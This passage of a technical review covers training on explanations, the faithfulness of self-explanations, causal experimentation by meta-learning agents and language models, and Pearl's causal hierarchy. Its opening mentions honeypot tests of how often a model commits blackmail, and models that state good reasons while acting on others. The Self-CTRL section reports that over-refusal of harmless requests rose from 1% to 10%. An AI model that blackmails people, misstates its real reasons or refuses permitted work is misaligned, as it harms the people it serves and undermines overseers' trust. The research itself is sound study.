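A common objection to training on reasons is that a model may learn to state good reasons but act on different ones. This matters little for the training benefit, because the honeypots measure how often a model commits blackmail, whatever reasons it gives. Ludan and colleagues likewise say they do not take the explanations to be faithful accounts of how their model decides. Faithfulness matters when people want to use the stated reasons to predict or supervise a model.

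Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, measured how faithful models' self-explanations are by asking models to classify a text and name the word that mattered most. They then blanked out that word and checked whether the classification changed. When the task was to classify the sentiment of short messages, the classification changed in only 12% of cases with a 7-billion-parameter model and 14% with a 13-billion-parameter one.

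To create better explanations for training, the researchers blanked out each word in turn and measured its influence I on the model's prediction ŷ:

I(w) = p(ŷ given the text) − p(ŷ given the text without w)

They trained the models to name the word with the highest value. The score rose to 30% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. Training on the correct classifications left the score almost unchanged, so getting better at the task did not make the explanations more faithful. A few combinations of model, task and explanation style scored worse. The highest possible score is low because one word often does not decide the classification. Even the words chosen by measured influence changed the classification in only 34% of cases for the smaller model, so a score of 12% does not mean that 88% of the explanations were false.

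A model can also learn to match its general statements about itself to its conduct. In *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a language model separately writes an explanation e of how it handles a type of request and a response y to one such request. A function φ scores how well the explanation predicts the response, and reinforcement learning minimises

L = −E[ φ(e, y) ]

The researchers can update only the explanations, only the behaviour, or both. In a first test, the model learned to produce sequences of flips for imaginary coins, each with its own probability of heads, and also had to state these probabilities. For ten coins left out of the consistency training, the R² between the stated probabilities and the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64 (1 would be a perfect match). A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other coins reached 0.62.

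The second test concerned requests that a model might refuse. Another language model read the stated rules and wrote requests that the rules implied the model would refuse. Llama 3.1-8B refused 36% of these requests before training. After training that changed only the explanations, it refused 92%, while still complying with 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. The increase came mainly from more accurate rules.

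Changing the model's behaviour to fit its rules made it safer but had mixed effects on how well the rules predicted what it would do. On a standard set of harmful requests, the share that got past its safeguards fell from 15% to 0.5%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%. On the test with newly written requests, the model refused 62% of those that its rules implied it would refuse, up from 36%. But seeing the stated rules made an outside model worse at predicting borderline refusals, and by more than before training. A comparison model, whose judge scored its behaviour without seeing any stated rule, did slightly better on the newly written requests. These results give little reason to think that the stated rules were guiding the behaviour.

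A model can also easily achieve consistency by giving an empty explanation. In early attempts, the model often claimed to follow the rule "be safe" in every situation, which is compatible with almost any behaviour. Pres and colleagues countered this by asking for specific conditions and by using several judges with different ethical views, who would agree about a rule only if it was precise. The training data must also include requests on both sides of the rule. Qwen3-8B complied with nearly everything, so there were hardly any refusals to check its explanations against.

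## Learning to run experiments by trial and reward

Training on explanations works only if somebody already knows the correct explanation. An agent that can intervene could find out for itself which feature matters, but it would have to know which experiments to run and how to use the results. Researchers have tested whether agents can learn both skills from reward.

### What an intervention adds

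*Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of exercise (E), cardiac health (H) and age (A). Age influences both exercise and cardiac health, and exercise may influence cardiac health too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half the population is young, and that 80% of the young but 20% of the old exercise. The table shows the share of people with healthy hearts in each group.

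| Age | With exercise | Without exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 90% | 80% |
| Old | 50% | 40% |

In both age groups, exercise raises the share by 10 percentage points. But somebody who compares everyone who exercises with everyone who does not will find 82% against 48%, a gap of 34 points, because four out of five people who exercise are young. This comparison uses the ordinary conditional probability:

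p(H | E) = Σ_A p(H | E, A) × p(A | E)

Now suppose that an experimenter decides by coin toss who exercises. Age then has no influence on exercise, so both groups contain the same mix of young and old, and the shares are 70% and 60%. In the *do-notation* of Judea Pearl, the probability is now:

p(H | do(E)) = Σ_A p(H | E, A) × p(A)

The only change is from p(A | E) to p(A). In a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, do(E) removes the arrow from age to exercise and keeps the others.

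An observer who has recorded everyone's age can estimate each term in the second formula without running the experiment. Without the ages, the observer has only the 82% and the 48%, which are consistent both with exercise causing the whole gap and with exercise doing nothing while a hidden factor causes it. More observations of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, but an intervention would.

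### Learning a procedure

Researchers change the causal structure from one episode to the next so that the agent has to learn a procedure for finding out what is different each time. They call this *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. If the structure were the same in every episode, the agent could learn which action earns reward and would never need to experiment.

Learning to run experiments by trial and reward involves two loops. In the outer loop, reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the network's weights over many episodes. In the inner loop, the weights stay the same within an episode, but the network's memory collects observations, actions and rewards, and the agent's next action depends on them. Suppose an agent plays two slot machines, one of which pays out more often, and the better machine is chosen anew in each episode. The outer loop can train the agent to try both machines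 and then stay with the one that pays out more often, but not to prefer the left machine in every episode. Because the inner loop does not change the weights, researchers can freeze them after training and test whether the agent still learns in a new episode.

### Causal reasoning from reward alone

Dasgupta and colleagues used this method without explanations. Each episode had a new causal graph of five variables. Every variable was the sum of the variables that influenced it, each weighted by −1 or 1, plus a little noise. One variable was always hidden from the agent and could act as a confounder, like age in the example. The agent had four steps to gather information about the other four. The environment then set one of these to −5, and the agent had to choose a variable, whose value became its reward.

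Choosing at random earns −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns about 0. An agent without memory reached 0.08. To do better, an agent has to work out which variables the −5 will push up. An agent's own interventions set a variable to +5, so it could not succeed just by repeating the best outcome it had seen. The researchers trained eight copies of each agent and tested them with frozen weights on 408 graphs that had not appeared in training, even under a different labelling of the variables.

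| Setting | What the agent can see in the four steps | Question at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Cases in which a variable of its choice happens to be 5 | Which variable will be highest if X is set to −5? |
| Interventional | What happens when it sets a variable of its choice to 5 | The same |
| Counterfactual | The same as in the interventional setting | Which would have been highest in the last step if X had been set to −5 instead? |

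In the observational setting, the agent earned more than a baseline that made optimal use of the exact correlations. It had an advantage only in episodes where another variable influenced the one set to −5. Suppose that B influences A. In undisturbed data, an extreme value of A suggests that B is extreme too, but setting A from outside does not change B. The agent had learned to account for this difference, which the baseline ignored.

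The agent may have been helped by the design of the task. The arrows in the graphs apparently all followed a fixed order of the variables, which is a simple way to rule out loops. An agent could learn this order over many episodes and then know in advance which of two correlated variables could be the cause, knowledge the baseline didn't have.

With real interventions, the agent did only slightly better overall than the observational agent (p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance). It did clearly better when the hidden variable influenced both the variable set to −5 and another variable. In these cases, as with the unrecorded ages, observation alone cannot generally determine the effect of an intervention.

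Counterfactual questions also require an estimate of the particular circumstances of a case. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that a person's health score is

100 − 0.5 × age + 3 × weekly hours of exercise + ε

where ε stands for everything else about that person. A 60-year-old who exercises for two hours a week has a score of 70. Without ε the formula gives 76, so ε must be −6. With five hours of exercise, this person's score would have been 100 − 30 + 15 − 6 = 79. In the experiment, the final step kept the noise from the step before, so an agent could use what it had seen to estimate the noise. The counterfactual agent did better than the interventional one only where the noise determined which variable was highest.

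In all three settings, agents that chose which variable to examine did better than agents that examined variables at random. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that their agents had learned good experimental design. However, there were four steps and four visible variables, so an agent could do well by examining them in the same order every time, while four random choices cover only 2.7 different variables on average. The comparison therefore shows that the agents learned to avoid repetition, but not that they adapted each experiment to the results of the last.

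The agents never had to output what they had inferred about the causal graph. *A Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Causal Discovery* (2022) trains a model to output an estimate of the graph and revise it as it performs a limited number of interventions. In a toy experiment, the model learned to use interventions to distinguish between causal structures.

### Four trials and a magic wand

In these graphs, the agent could read each variable directly as a number and set it with a single action. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to experiment when they had to recognise and compare objects in an image. They built a version of the grid world in which each episode consists of four odd-one-out trials. One dimension (colour, shape or texture) is correct throughout the episode, and the agent earns a reward only for choosing an object that is unique in that dimension.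 The correct dimension changes between episodes, and nothing the agent can see reveals it.

In the first three trials, no object is unique at the start. The agent has a magic wand, three extra actions that change the colour, shape or texture of an adjacent object. It can use the wand once per trial before choosing an object, and a correct choice earns a reward of 1. The fourth trial is a deconfounded test with three objects, each unique in a different way, and one distractor. The wand has no effect in this trial, and a correct choice earns a reward of 10. The episode lasts up to 512 steps in total. A written instruction, "Make an odd one out" or "Find the odd one out", indicates the type of trial.

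In the first three trials of an easy level, all four objects start out looking the same. If the agent turns one of four red squares green, that square becomes the only green object, and choosing it tests whether colour is the correct dimension. On the hard levels, the attributes come in pairs, and the wand changes an object to match the other pair. The table shows an example of the agent using the wand on the colour of object A.

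| Object | Colour before | Colour after | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | blue | square | striped |
| B | red | red | triangle | solid |
| C | blue | blue | square | solid |
| D | blue | blue | triangle | striped |

The unique object is now B, which the agent has not touched. To complete the experiment, the agent has to leave A, walk to B and choose it. Choosing A would never earn a reward, whichever dimension was correct. Shapes and textures still come in pairs, so a reward for B can only mean that colour is correct. The wand therefore lets the agent separate features that it could not separate by choosing any object in the confounded room.

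### The best strategy

An agent that knows the rules should test one dimension per trial until it earns a reward, and then repeat the test that worked. If it tests colour, then shape, then texture, it earns the following rewards.

| Correct dimension | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | colour: 1 | colour: 1 | colour: 1 | 10 | 13 |
| Shape | colour: 0 | shape: 1 | shape: 1 | 10 | 12 |
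| Texture | colour: 0 | shape: 0 | texture: 1 | 10 | 11 |

If each dimension is correct equally often, the agent earns an average of 2 over the first three trials and 10 in the last, for a total of 12. Two failed tests are enough to identify texture as the correct dimension, so the third trial then adds a reward but no information.

An agent that tests only colour, three times, earns an average reward of 1 in the early trials. If it then ignores the results and guesses among the three unique objects in the last trial, it earns another 3.3 on average. If it uses the results, it chooses correctly whenever colour was rewarded and has a 50% chance otherwise, so it earns an average of 6.7 in the last trial instead.

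Lampinen and colleagues made the last reward large to encourage the agent to experiment. But experimenting also earns the most reward in the first three trials alone, because trying a new dimension after a failure is the best way to get the next reward. The agent never has to give up reward to gain information, whereas a scientist often has to spend time or money on an experiment. The task therefore tests whether an agent can find and remember the correct dimension, but not whether it would give up reward to do so.

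### Results with and without explanations

As in the basic game, the agents learned to predict property explanations and reward explanations. Here the reward explanations also included the correct dimension, for example "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares". The table shows the success rates at the end of training, with the standard deviation over four runs.

| Levels | With explanations | Without explanations |
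|---|---|---|
| Easy | 96.9% ± 0.3 | 24.0% ± 0.6 |
| Hard | 90.5% ± 1.6 | 24.6% ± 1.2 |

The graphs in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* plot "final choice accuracy", so these percentages measure accuracy only on the fourth trial. They do not show how many of the first three trials the agents spent on useful experiments, or in what order they tested the dimensions.

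The objects in the last trial give no clue to the correct dimension, so an agent that had not experimented could do no better than one in three. An agent that tested only one dimension per episode could reach at most 67%. Given their scores, agents with explanations must have tested a second dimension in most of the episodes where the first test failed, and remembered the results until the end.

Agents without explanations performed as if they were choosing at random from all four objects. They did not even learn to avoid the distractor, which alone would have raised their score to 33%.

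### Why reward was not enough

Lampinen and colleagues write that agents could in principle learn this task from reward alone. One likely obstacle is that running experiments and using their results are useful only together. An agent that chooses at random in the last trial earns the reward of 10 about one time in four, whatever it did before. The large reward therefore does not favour good experiments until the agent can use their results, and the agent cannot learn to use results before it has begun to run experiments. The small early rewards do favour a successful test, but a beginner that uses the wand on a random attribute and then chooses a random object succeeds only about one time in twelve.

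Predicting explanations can train the agent's memory before it can do either half of the task well. After each choice, the network must predict the name of the correct dimension. The table shows the lowest average loss the network can reach on that word if each dimension is equally likely.

| Results so far | Dimensions still possible | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No useful test | 3 | log 3 ≈ 1.10 |
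| Colour test failed | 2 | log 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| Colour and shape tests failed | 1 | 0 |
| Any test rewarded | 1 | 0 |

To reach these values, the network has to remember which attribute it changed, which object it chose and whether it earned a reward, and combine this information across trials. The policy needs the result in the last trial. Even accidental experiments help train the network to make this inference, long before the policy experiments on purpose. The agent still has to learn from reward which experiments to run.

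This account also fits the earlier finding that only reward explanations, when used alone, led to any learning on the hard levels. Property explanations do not mention the hidden dimension, so a network can predict them perfectly without inferring anything from an experiment.

### How much the agents had to discover

The explanations named the correct dimension during training, but only as a prediction target, so the agents could not carry the name from one trial to the next. In both training and testing, the agents had to infer the dimension from their own actions and rewards, and in this sense they learned to experiment.

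The agents learned to experiment with a teacher who knew the hidden variable in every episode. Lampinen and colleagues cite earlier work in which training an agent to identify the current task improved meta-learning, and they expect that predictions without language could serve the same purpose as explanations. An agent trained to output one of three labels for the correct dimension might therefore do as well as one that predicts whole sentences. Lampinen and colleagues did not test this, so their experiment is better evidence for naming the hidden cause than for using language to do it. The experiment also doesn't show how to train an agent when even the teacher doesn't know the cause.

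The agents of Dasgupta and colleagues learned to experiment from reward alone, so explanations do not seem essential for learning this skill. Those agents received numbers as input and could intervene in one step. The odd-one-out agent, however, has to recognise attributes in pixels, walk to an object, change it and, on the hard levels, find another object that has become unique. Explanations may have helped mainly with these additional difficulties.

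The wand also removes much of the work of designing an experiment. It changes exactly one attribute, and there are only three hypotheses to test. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, points out that an agent in a physical environment usually has no "intervene on X" action. It can move and push things, and must learn which sequences of these actions change one variable in a targeted way. Lansdell used meta-learning to train agents in this harder setting. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper on passive learning that the experiments available to their agents were few and heavily constrained.

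Lampinen and colleagues also trained their agents on intermediate levels, in which some attributes came in pairs and others were the same on all objects. These levels helped the agents progress from the easy levels to the hardest ones, so the 90.5% on hard levels is the result of explanations together with a *curriculum*, a series of tasks of increasing difficulty.

Dasgupta and colleagues tested their agents on causal graphs that were new to them. In the wand experiment, colour, shape and texture had each been the correct dimension in many training episodes, so the agents only had to find out which of three familiar dimensions was correct. The results do not show whether they would have tested a fourth, such as size, if the wand could have changed it.

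*Alchemy* (2021), a first-person video game, offers a broader set of possibilities. Each game has a new hidden causal structure, and the player has to experiment and then use the results to plan a sequence of actions. Lampinen and colleagues cite a finding from this game that agents did better when they also learned to predict features relevant to the task. Such predictions are close to explanations, though they need not link the agent's own actions to the rules of the game.

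## Learning to experiment from records of experiments

The agents with the magic wand learned to experiment by doing experiments, but people also learn about experiments by reading about them. In their 2023 paper on passive learning, Lampinen and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to experiment from recordings alone and then use the skill on problems not in the recordings. A well-known argument suggests it could not.

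### Pearl's objection

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one.

| Level | Example | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What does a symptom suggest about a disease? | P(y given x) |
| Intervention | Will aspirin cure my headache if I take it? | P(y given do(x)) |
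| Counterfactuals | Was it the aspirin that cured it? | P(yₓ given x′, y′) |

A shop's sales records, for example, do not show what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers may have been behaving differently when it raised prices before. Pearl concludes that a system that only fits recorded data stays at the level of association, regardless of its training objective or how much data it has. An imitator is such a system, since it learns only which action the expert is likely to take next.

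The objection is weaker if the records describe interventions. Pearl writes that randomised trials can be used to estimate P(y given do(x)), and Lampinen and colleagues point out that a trial's results do not become observational when somebody reads about them instead of running the trial. "Passive" describes how a learner gets its data, and "observational" describes how the data arose. But the reader needs to know that there was an intervention. To somebody unaware of the coin toss in the exercise example, the results would look like an ordinary survey.

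Pearl has since changed his position for a similar reason. In an interview, *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), he said he had not considered that training text could contain causal information. He still doubted that ChatGPT had a causal model, because it had to be prompted again for a new problem with the same structure as one it had just solved.

### A strategy that an agent can imitate

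Records of old experiments contain no information about a new system with different causes. The formal argument of Lampinen and colleagues is that an agent can learn a procedure from the records instead. Suppose that each recording shows an expert dealing with a different causal graph in two phases:

do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then do(Xᵢ = x) to reach a goal

In the first phase, the expert intervenes on every variable in turn. The agent can easily imitate this because the sequence is the same for every graph. When the agent repeats the sequence on a new graph, the results give it interventional information that was not in its training data. In the second phase, the expert uses the results to choose an action. The agent now has everything needed for that choice in its memory, so it can in principle learn to make the choice by imitation.

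This is consistent with Pearl's hierarchy, because the answer about the new graph comes from new interventions. Experiments still need to test whether a trained network carries out the procedure on unfamiliar graphs and whether it draws the right conclusions from results unlike those in the recordings it was trained on.

The argument assumes a finite number of variables, no causal loops, and an agent that can see and set every variable. It also assumes that effects add up. If some causes act only in pairs, the agent has to test pairs as well. With five variables, this raises the number of interventions from 5 to 15. A single noisy test per variable could miss a weak effect. The recordings must show experts who experiment thoroughly and then act well, and the agent must be free to intervene after training.

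### Five variables and a missing link

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument on graphs of five variables, A to E. Each episode has a new graph, in which each variable has zero, one or two causes, with weights between −2 and 2. A variable's value is the weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and the simulator multiplies negative results by 0.2. The agent has five steps to explore, and in each it sets one variable to 4 or −4 and sees all the values before and after. It then receives a cue naming the variable whose value it has to maximize.

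The expert starts with a randomly chosen variable and works through the others in order, choosing a value of 4 or −4 at random for each. It then chooses the best intervention for the goal. The agent learns to predict the expert's actions and never sees the same recording twice.

In the training graphs, D never influences E, even indirectly, though a shared cause may make the two correlated. An imitator could therefore learn never to use D to raise E, a shortcut that fits every recording. The network's design doesn't make this shortcut harder to learn, since each variable has its own inputs and actions. In the test graphs, E depends mostly on D. In one condition, D is the best variable to set, and in the other, D lies on the path from the best variable to E.

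The researchers compared the agent's final choices with the expert's and with those of four simpler strategies.

| Baseline | What it does to raise the goal variable |
|---|---|
| Value | Repeats the test after which the goal variable was highest |
| Change | Picks the test that changed the goal variable most, and reverses the sign if the change was downward |
| Total correlation | Fits a separate line from each variable to the goal and sets the variable with the steepest slope |
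| Partial correlation | Does the same with one regression on all the variables together |

A small made-up graph shows how the first two can go wrong. Suppose A influences E with weight 0.8 and D influences E with weight −1.5, with no other links and no noise. All variables start at 0, and the agent tests each one by setting it to 4.

| Test | Weighted sum at E | Value of E | Value of E with the opposite sign |
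|---|---|---|---|
| A = 4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | −0.64 |
| D = 4 | −6 | −1.2 | 6 |
| E = 4 | (set directly) | 4 | −4 |

The agent sees the third column but not the fourth. The value baseline sets E to 4 again, and so does the change baseline, because 4 is also the largest change. An agent that has learned how these graphs work can tell that −1.2 is −6 scaled down, and that setting D to −4 should raise E to 6.

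Both baselines would also have found the best action if the agent had happened to test D with −4. If negative values had not been shrunk, the change baseline would have found it either way. The baselines and the expert therefore often agree, so a high reward alone would not show that the agent reasons causally.

The correlational baselines fail for other reasons. Selecting by total correlation can yield a variable that merely shares a cause with the goal. Selecting by partial correlation can miss an indirect cause. If A affects E only through D, A's slope drops to about zero once the regression includes D, even when setting A would be best.

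Over five training runs, the agents earned close to the highest possible reward on the training graphs and in both test conditions. Their choices agreed with the expert's significantly more often than with those of any baseline. In a version without the nonlinearity, the baselines came closer to the expert, as the example suggests, and the agents' advantage shrank. Agents trained on these linear graphs still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

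Another of Pearl's doubts concerned untried actions. He told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning reaches "level one and three-fourths" of the hierarchy, because a program that has tried some chess moves can infer nothing about a move it has not tried. The graph agent tests each variable with only one sign, so in about half of its episodes the best action is one it has not tried, and it has to infer that action's effect. It never has to predict the effect of two interventions together, which was Pearl's other example.

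### What broke the strategy

Lampinen and colleagues trained some agents that could only watch the variables vary naturally during the exploration phase, and others that had no exploration phase. Both groups did much worse than the agents that could intervene, even on graphs of the kind they had trained on, though watching was better than no exploration. The intervening agents' success therefore depended on new information from their interventions and not only on what they had learned about graphs in general.

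The strategy also needed varied recordings. The original training set allowed 1,277 graph structures, and the researchers made two smaller sets by forbidding more links. The middle column of the table follows from their rules about which variables may influence which.

| Training structures | Variables that D may influence in training | Performance on the test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,277 | A, B, C | Close to optimal |
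| 428 | A, B | Noticeably weaker |
| 195 | A | Poor, with signs of overfitting as training went on |

The agents lacked variety in structures, though they had enough episodes because each structure can come with endlessly many different weights. The smaller sets also contained fewer kinds of effect that D could have, so the agents had less chance to learn that setting D could be useful. The experiment does not separate this reduced chance to learn about D from the smaller number of structures.

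### Choosing which variables to test

Testing every variable soon becomes impractical, so scientists use background knowledge to decide which ones to test. To imitate this, Lampinen and colleagues increased the number of variables to ten, of which only five mattered in each episode. The agent received a cue marking those five, and the expert tested only them. The recordings left out some sets of five variables entirely, along with some causal links.

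The agents quickly learned to handle the missing sets. They tested each relevant variable once and no irrelevant ones, then used the results to earn high rewards. They could not have done this by memorising a list, since the right list depended on the cue. The correlational baselines did very badly here because, with five irrelevant variables and only five tests, at least one irrelevant variable is likely to correlate with the goal by chance.

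The agents did not have to work out which variables mattered, and the expert did not use the result of one test to adjust its plan for another.

### The four-trial task from recordings

The wand game does require such changes of plan, because a good player stops testing new dimensions once one earns a reward. Lampinen and colleagues programmed an expert that tests colour, shape and texture in that order, keeps using the first dimension that works, and chooses by that dimension in the final trial. The agents learned from recordings of this expert and also learned to predict explanations, as in the original version.

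In one test, the researchers withheld about 20% of the combinations of features from training. The agents did as well on these combinations as on familiar ones, which the researchers do not find surprising. A stricter test used the hard arrangement, in which changing one object with the wand makes a different object unique. No training episode had this arrangement in more than two of the three dimensions, but the agents still performed well when all three had it. Each condition had three training runs.

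Agents without explanations learned much less effectively and did worse in both tests, even though the expert had already found useful experiments for them to imitate. Difficulty finding such experiments probably held back the agents trained by reward. One possible reason agents learned less from the recordings alone is that most recorded actions are steps towards an object, and few depend on the result of an earlier trial. The imitation loss then does little to train the network to remember those results, whereas the explanation after each choice, supplied by somebody who knew the answer, directly concerns the hidden dimension.

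### When an imitator takes its own actions as evidence

Imitation can fail even if the expert never makes a mistake. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is, so every recording shows the expert opening a box and finding it. A model trained on these recordings correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model picks a box at random, it makes the same prediction but is right only half the time.

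Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. The location of the prize, θ, is a hidden confounder, because it determines both the expert's action a and the outcome o. The two ways of updating a belief about θ are

P(θ given a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a given θ) × P(o given θ, a)

P(θ given do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o given θ, a)

The first is correct when the expert, who knows θ, chose the action. The second omits the middle term because an action the model chose without knowing θ is not evidence about θ.

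Their second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best but plays it only 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose that the model starts with a belief of 20% in each machine and plays the third. By the two formulas, its belief that the third machine is the best becomes:

| Result | Treating the action as the expert's | Treating it as its own |
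|---|---|---|
| Payout | 82% | 43% |
| No payout | 33% | 8% |

In the first column, the model becomes more confident in the machine even after a loss. In a demonstration with three runs of 20 rounds, this way of updating made the model settle mainly on a wrong machine in two runs. With the second formula, it found the best machine in all three.

Ortega and colleagues propose *counterfactual teaching*, a training method in which the model acts and the expert then shows what it would have done in the same situation. The expert must be present throughout training, because a recording doesn't show how an episode would continue once the model acts differently from the expert. More recordings do not solve this, because a second recording that starts with the model's action may come from a case with a different θ. The researchers conclude that in general an agent cannot learn to imitate an expert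 from demonstrations alone, and that imitation "requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

Lampinen and colleagues do not dispute this. They present their experiments as cases where passive learning works despite confounding, and suggest using explanations to add the expert's knowledge to the recordings. The formulas also indicate why their agents avoid the delusion. In the graph experiment, the expert explores the same way whatever the graph is, so P(a given θ) is the same for every θ and cancels out. In the wand game, the expert's actions depend on the correct dimension, but only through rewards that the agent can also see. Given the history, the action therefore adds no information about θ, and the two formulas again agree.

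The positive result therefore depends on the recordings showing people who are still finding out the answer, rather than people who already know it from a private source. Text written by people contains both. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the text it learned from, a writer who names an author usually knows the name, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence and repeat it with confidence.

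When the expert's private information affects the recordings, a causal diagram can also make up for what is missing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to choose which observations each action should depend on. In a simulation, an imitator that used this selection matched the expert, while ordinary behavioural cloning did not.

### What active learning still adds

Douglas and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions and their outcomes also removes the delusion, without needing an expert. In the boxes example, the new data would include cases in which the model found a frog, so it would stop expecting the prize every time. The outcomes have to come from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text simply goes back into its training data, retraining will confirm its delusions.

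Retraining also helps when the recordings come from poor players. In a game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond, so only a third of the winners started with one. A model trained on their games and told to play like a winner will therefore usually start with a heart, even though it would always win after starting with a diamond, because it would choose diamonds in the next two rounds. If the model repeatedly retrains on its own winning games, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

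Lampinen and colleagues used a nearly optimal expert, so their agents did not face this problem. They state that their results do not show that passive learning is as good as active learning, which can be more efficient for people, animals and reinforcement learners. An agent that has seen only good behaviour may not have learned how to recover from its own mistakes. The researchers expect agents with some active training to develop more robust causal strategies than agents trained only on recordings.

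Their graphs were also small and free of loops, whereas many real systems contain feedback. The researchers gave each agent inputs and actions that matched the variables in its graphs, so the agent did not have to identify the variables itself.

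## How well language-model agents experiment

Language models learn from many descriptions of experiments, including scientific papers and accounts of people debugging programs. The formal argument for passive learning implies that they could pick up an experimental strategy from these records and apply it to new problems. To do this, a model must choose an informative intervention, draw the right conclusion from the result, and act on that conclusion. A success rate alone does not show which of these a failing model cannot do.

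### Chinchilla and the held-out dimension

In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict the next token of text. They turned the wand game into written descriptions, with three objects instead of four and no walking. Each prompt contained four complete example games played by an expert, such as this one:

| Trial | Objects | Change to one object | Result of the choice | Explanation in the prompt |
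|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | three white striped squares | becomes pink | no reward | The dimension is not colour |
| 2 | three black striped ellipses | becomes a trapezoid | reward | The dimension is shape |
| 3 | three solid red pentagons | becomes striped | no reward | The dimension is not texture |
| 4 | solid purple ellipse, solid green trapezoid, striped green ellipse | none | reward for the trapezoid | The dimension is shape |

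The model then played a new game. In each of the first three trials, it picked an object and a dimension to change, and the program treated the changed object as the model's choice. After learning whether this choice earned a reward, the model wrote its own explanation. It also wrote out its reasoning before the final choice. All this text stayed in the prompt, so the model could use its earlier conclusions.

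In the four examples, the correct dimension was always one of the same two, and the test game used the third. Chinchilla generalised to this held-out dimension when the examples included both explanations and reasoning. When they included neither, it did not generalise, though it had some success on the two familiar dimensions. Explanations or reasoning alone also helped considerably, but the combination was more reliable. The model still did far better than chance when the researchers added a fourth object to the final trial as a distractor.

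This is mainly evidence that the model could draw a conclusion and act on it. The expert tested colour, shape and texture in that order in every example, even after finding the answer, so the model could choose its experiments by copying that order. When the expert stopped testing new dimensions after a success, the model did noticeably worse, and its performance collapsed if texture was the held-out dimension. Texture came last in the order, so in that case none of the examples contained a texture test or more than one failed test.

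The result also depended on choosing a good prompt. For each condition, the researchers drew ten sets of four examples, tried each set on 20 games and kept the best set. A randomly chosen prompt might well have done worse. The selection did not reveal the answer to the test, because these 20 games used only the two familiar dimensions.

### Blickets

Later studies let models choose their own experiments, mostly in a game that psychologists invented for children. Some objects in the game are "blickets", which can switch on a machine, and the player puts objects on the machine to find out which ones are blickets. Any blicket switches the machine on under a *disjunctive* (OR) rule, while a *conjunctive* (AND) rule requires all the blickets to be on it together. *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022) brought to machine learning a virtual version of the game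 that had first been used with children.

The AND rule can be harder to discover even for an unbiased player. Suppose there are four objects and the player knows that exactly two are blickets. With six possible pairs and two possible rules, there are 12 hypotheses. A result that reduces the hypotheses from N to M provides log₂(N/M) bits of information. The table shows what the player can expect from the first test.

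| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses left if it lights up | Hypotheses left if it stays off | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 bit |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| 4 | 12 | (cannot happen) | 0 bits |

A player who tests the objects one at a time needs at most three tests if the rule is OR. If the rule is AND, the machine stays off each time, and the number of hypotheses falls from 12 to 9, then 7, then 6. The player then knows the rule but still has to find the pair, which can take three more tests with several objects at once.

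In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave adults and six language models a four-object version with two blickets. Players could run as many tests as they liked before naming the blickets and the rule. The table shows how many got both right.

| Player | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
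| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek-chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

Even strong models fell short of the best people on the AND rule, as Samiei and colleagues emphasise. The researchers selected those people, six for each rule, because they had made no mistakes, so no model could have scored higher. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. Its successful AND games took about 10 tests, compared with 11 for successful adults and 8.5 for the selected group. The samples are small, and the 24 games per rule used only six arrangements, each played four times with the models' randomness set to zero.

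Two other groups of adults lacked full control over the tests. One group watched another person run tests and saw the results. With the AND rule, 45% of these observers identified the right objects, compared with 69% of the people who ran the tests. The other group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests, and only 12% of them succeeded. People therefore seem to learn most from a test when they both choose it and see its result.

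### Where models lose information

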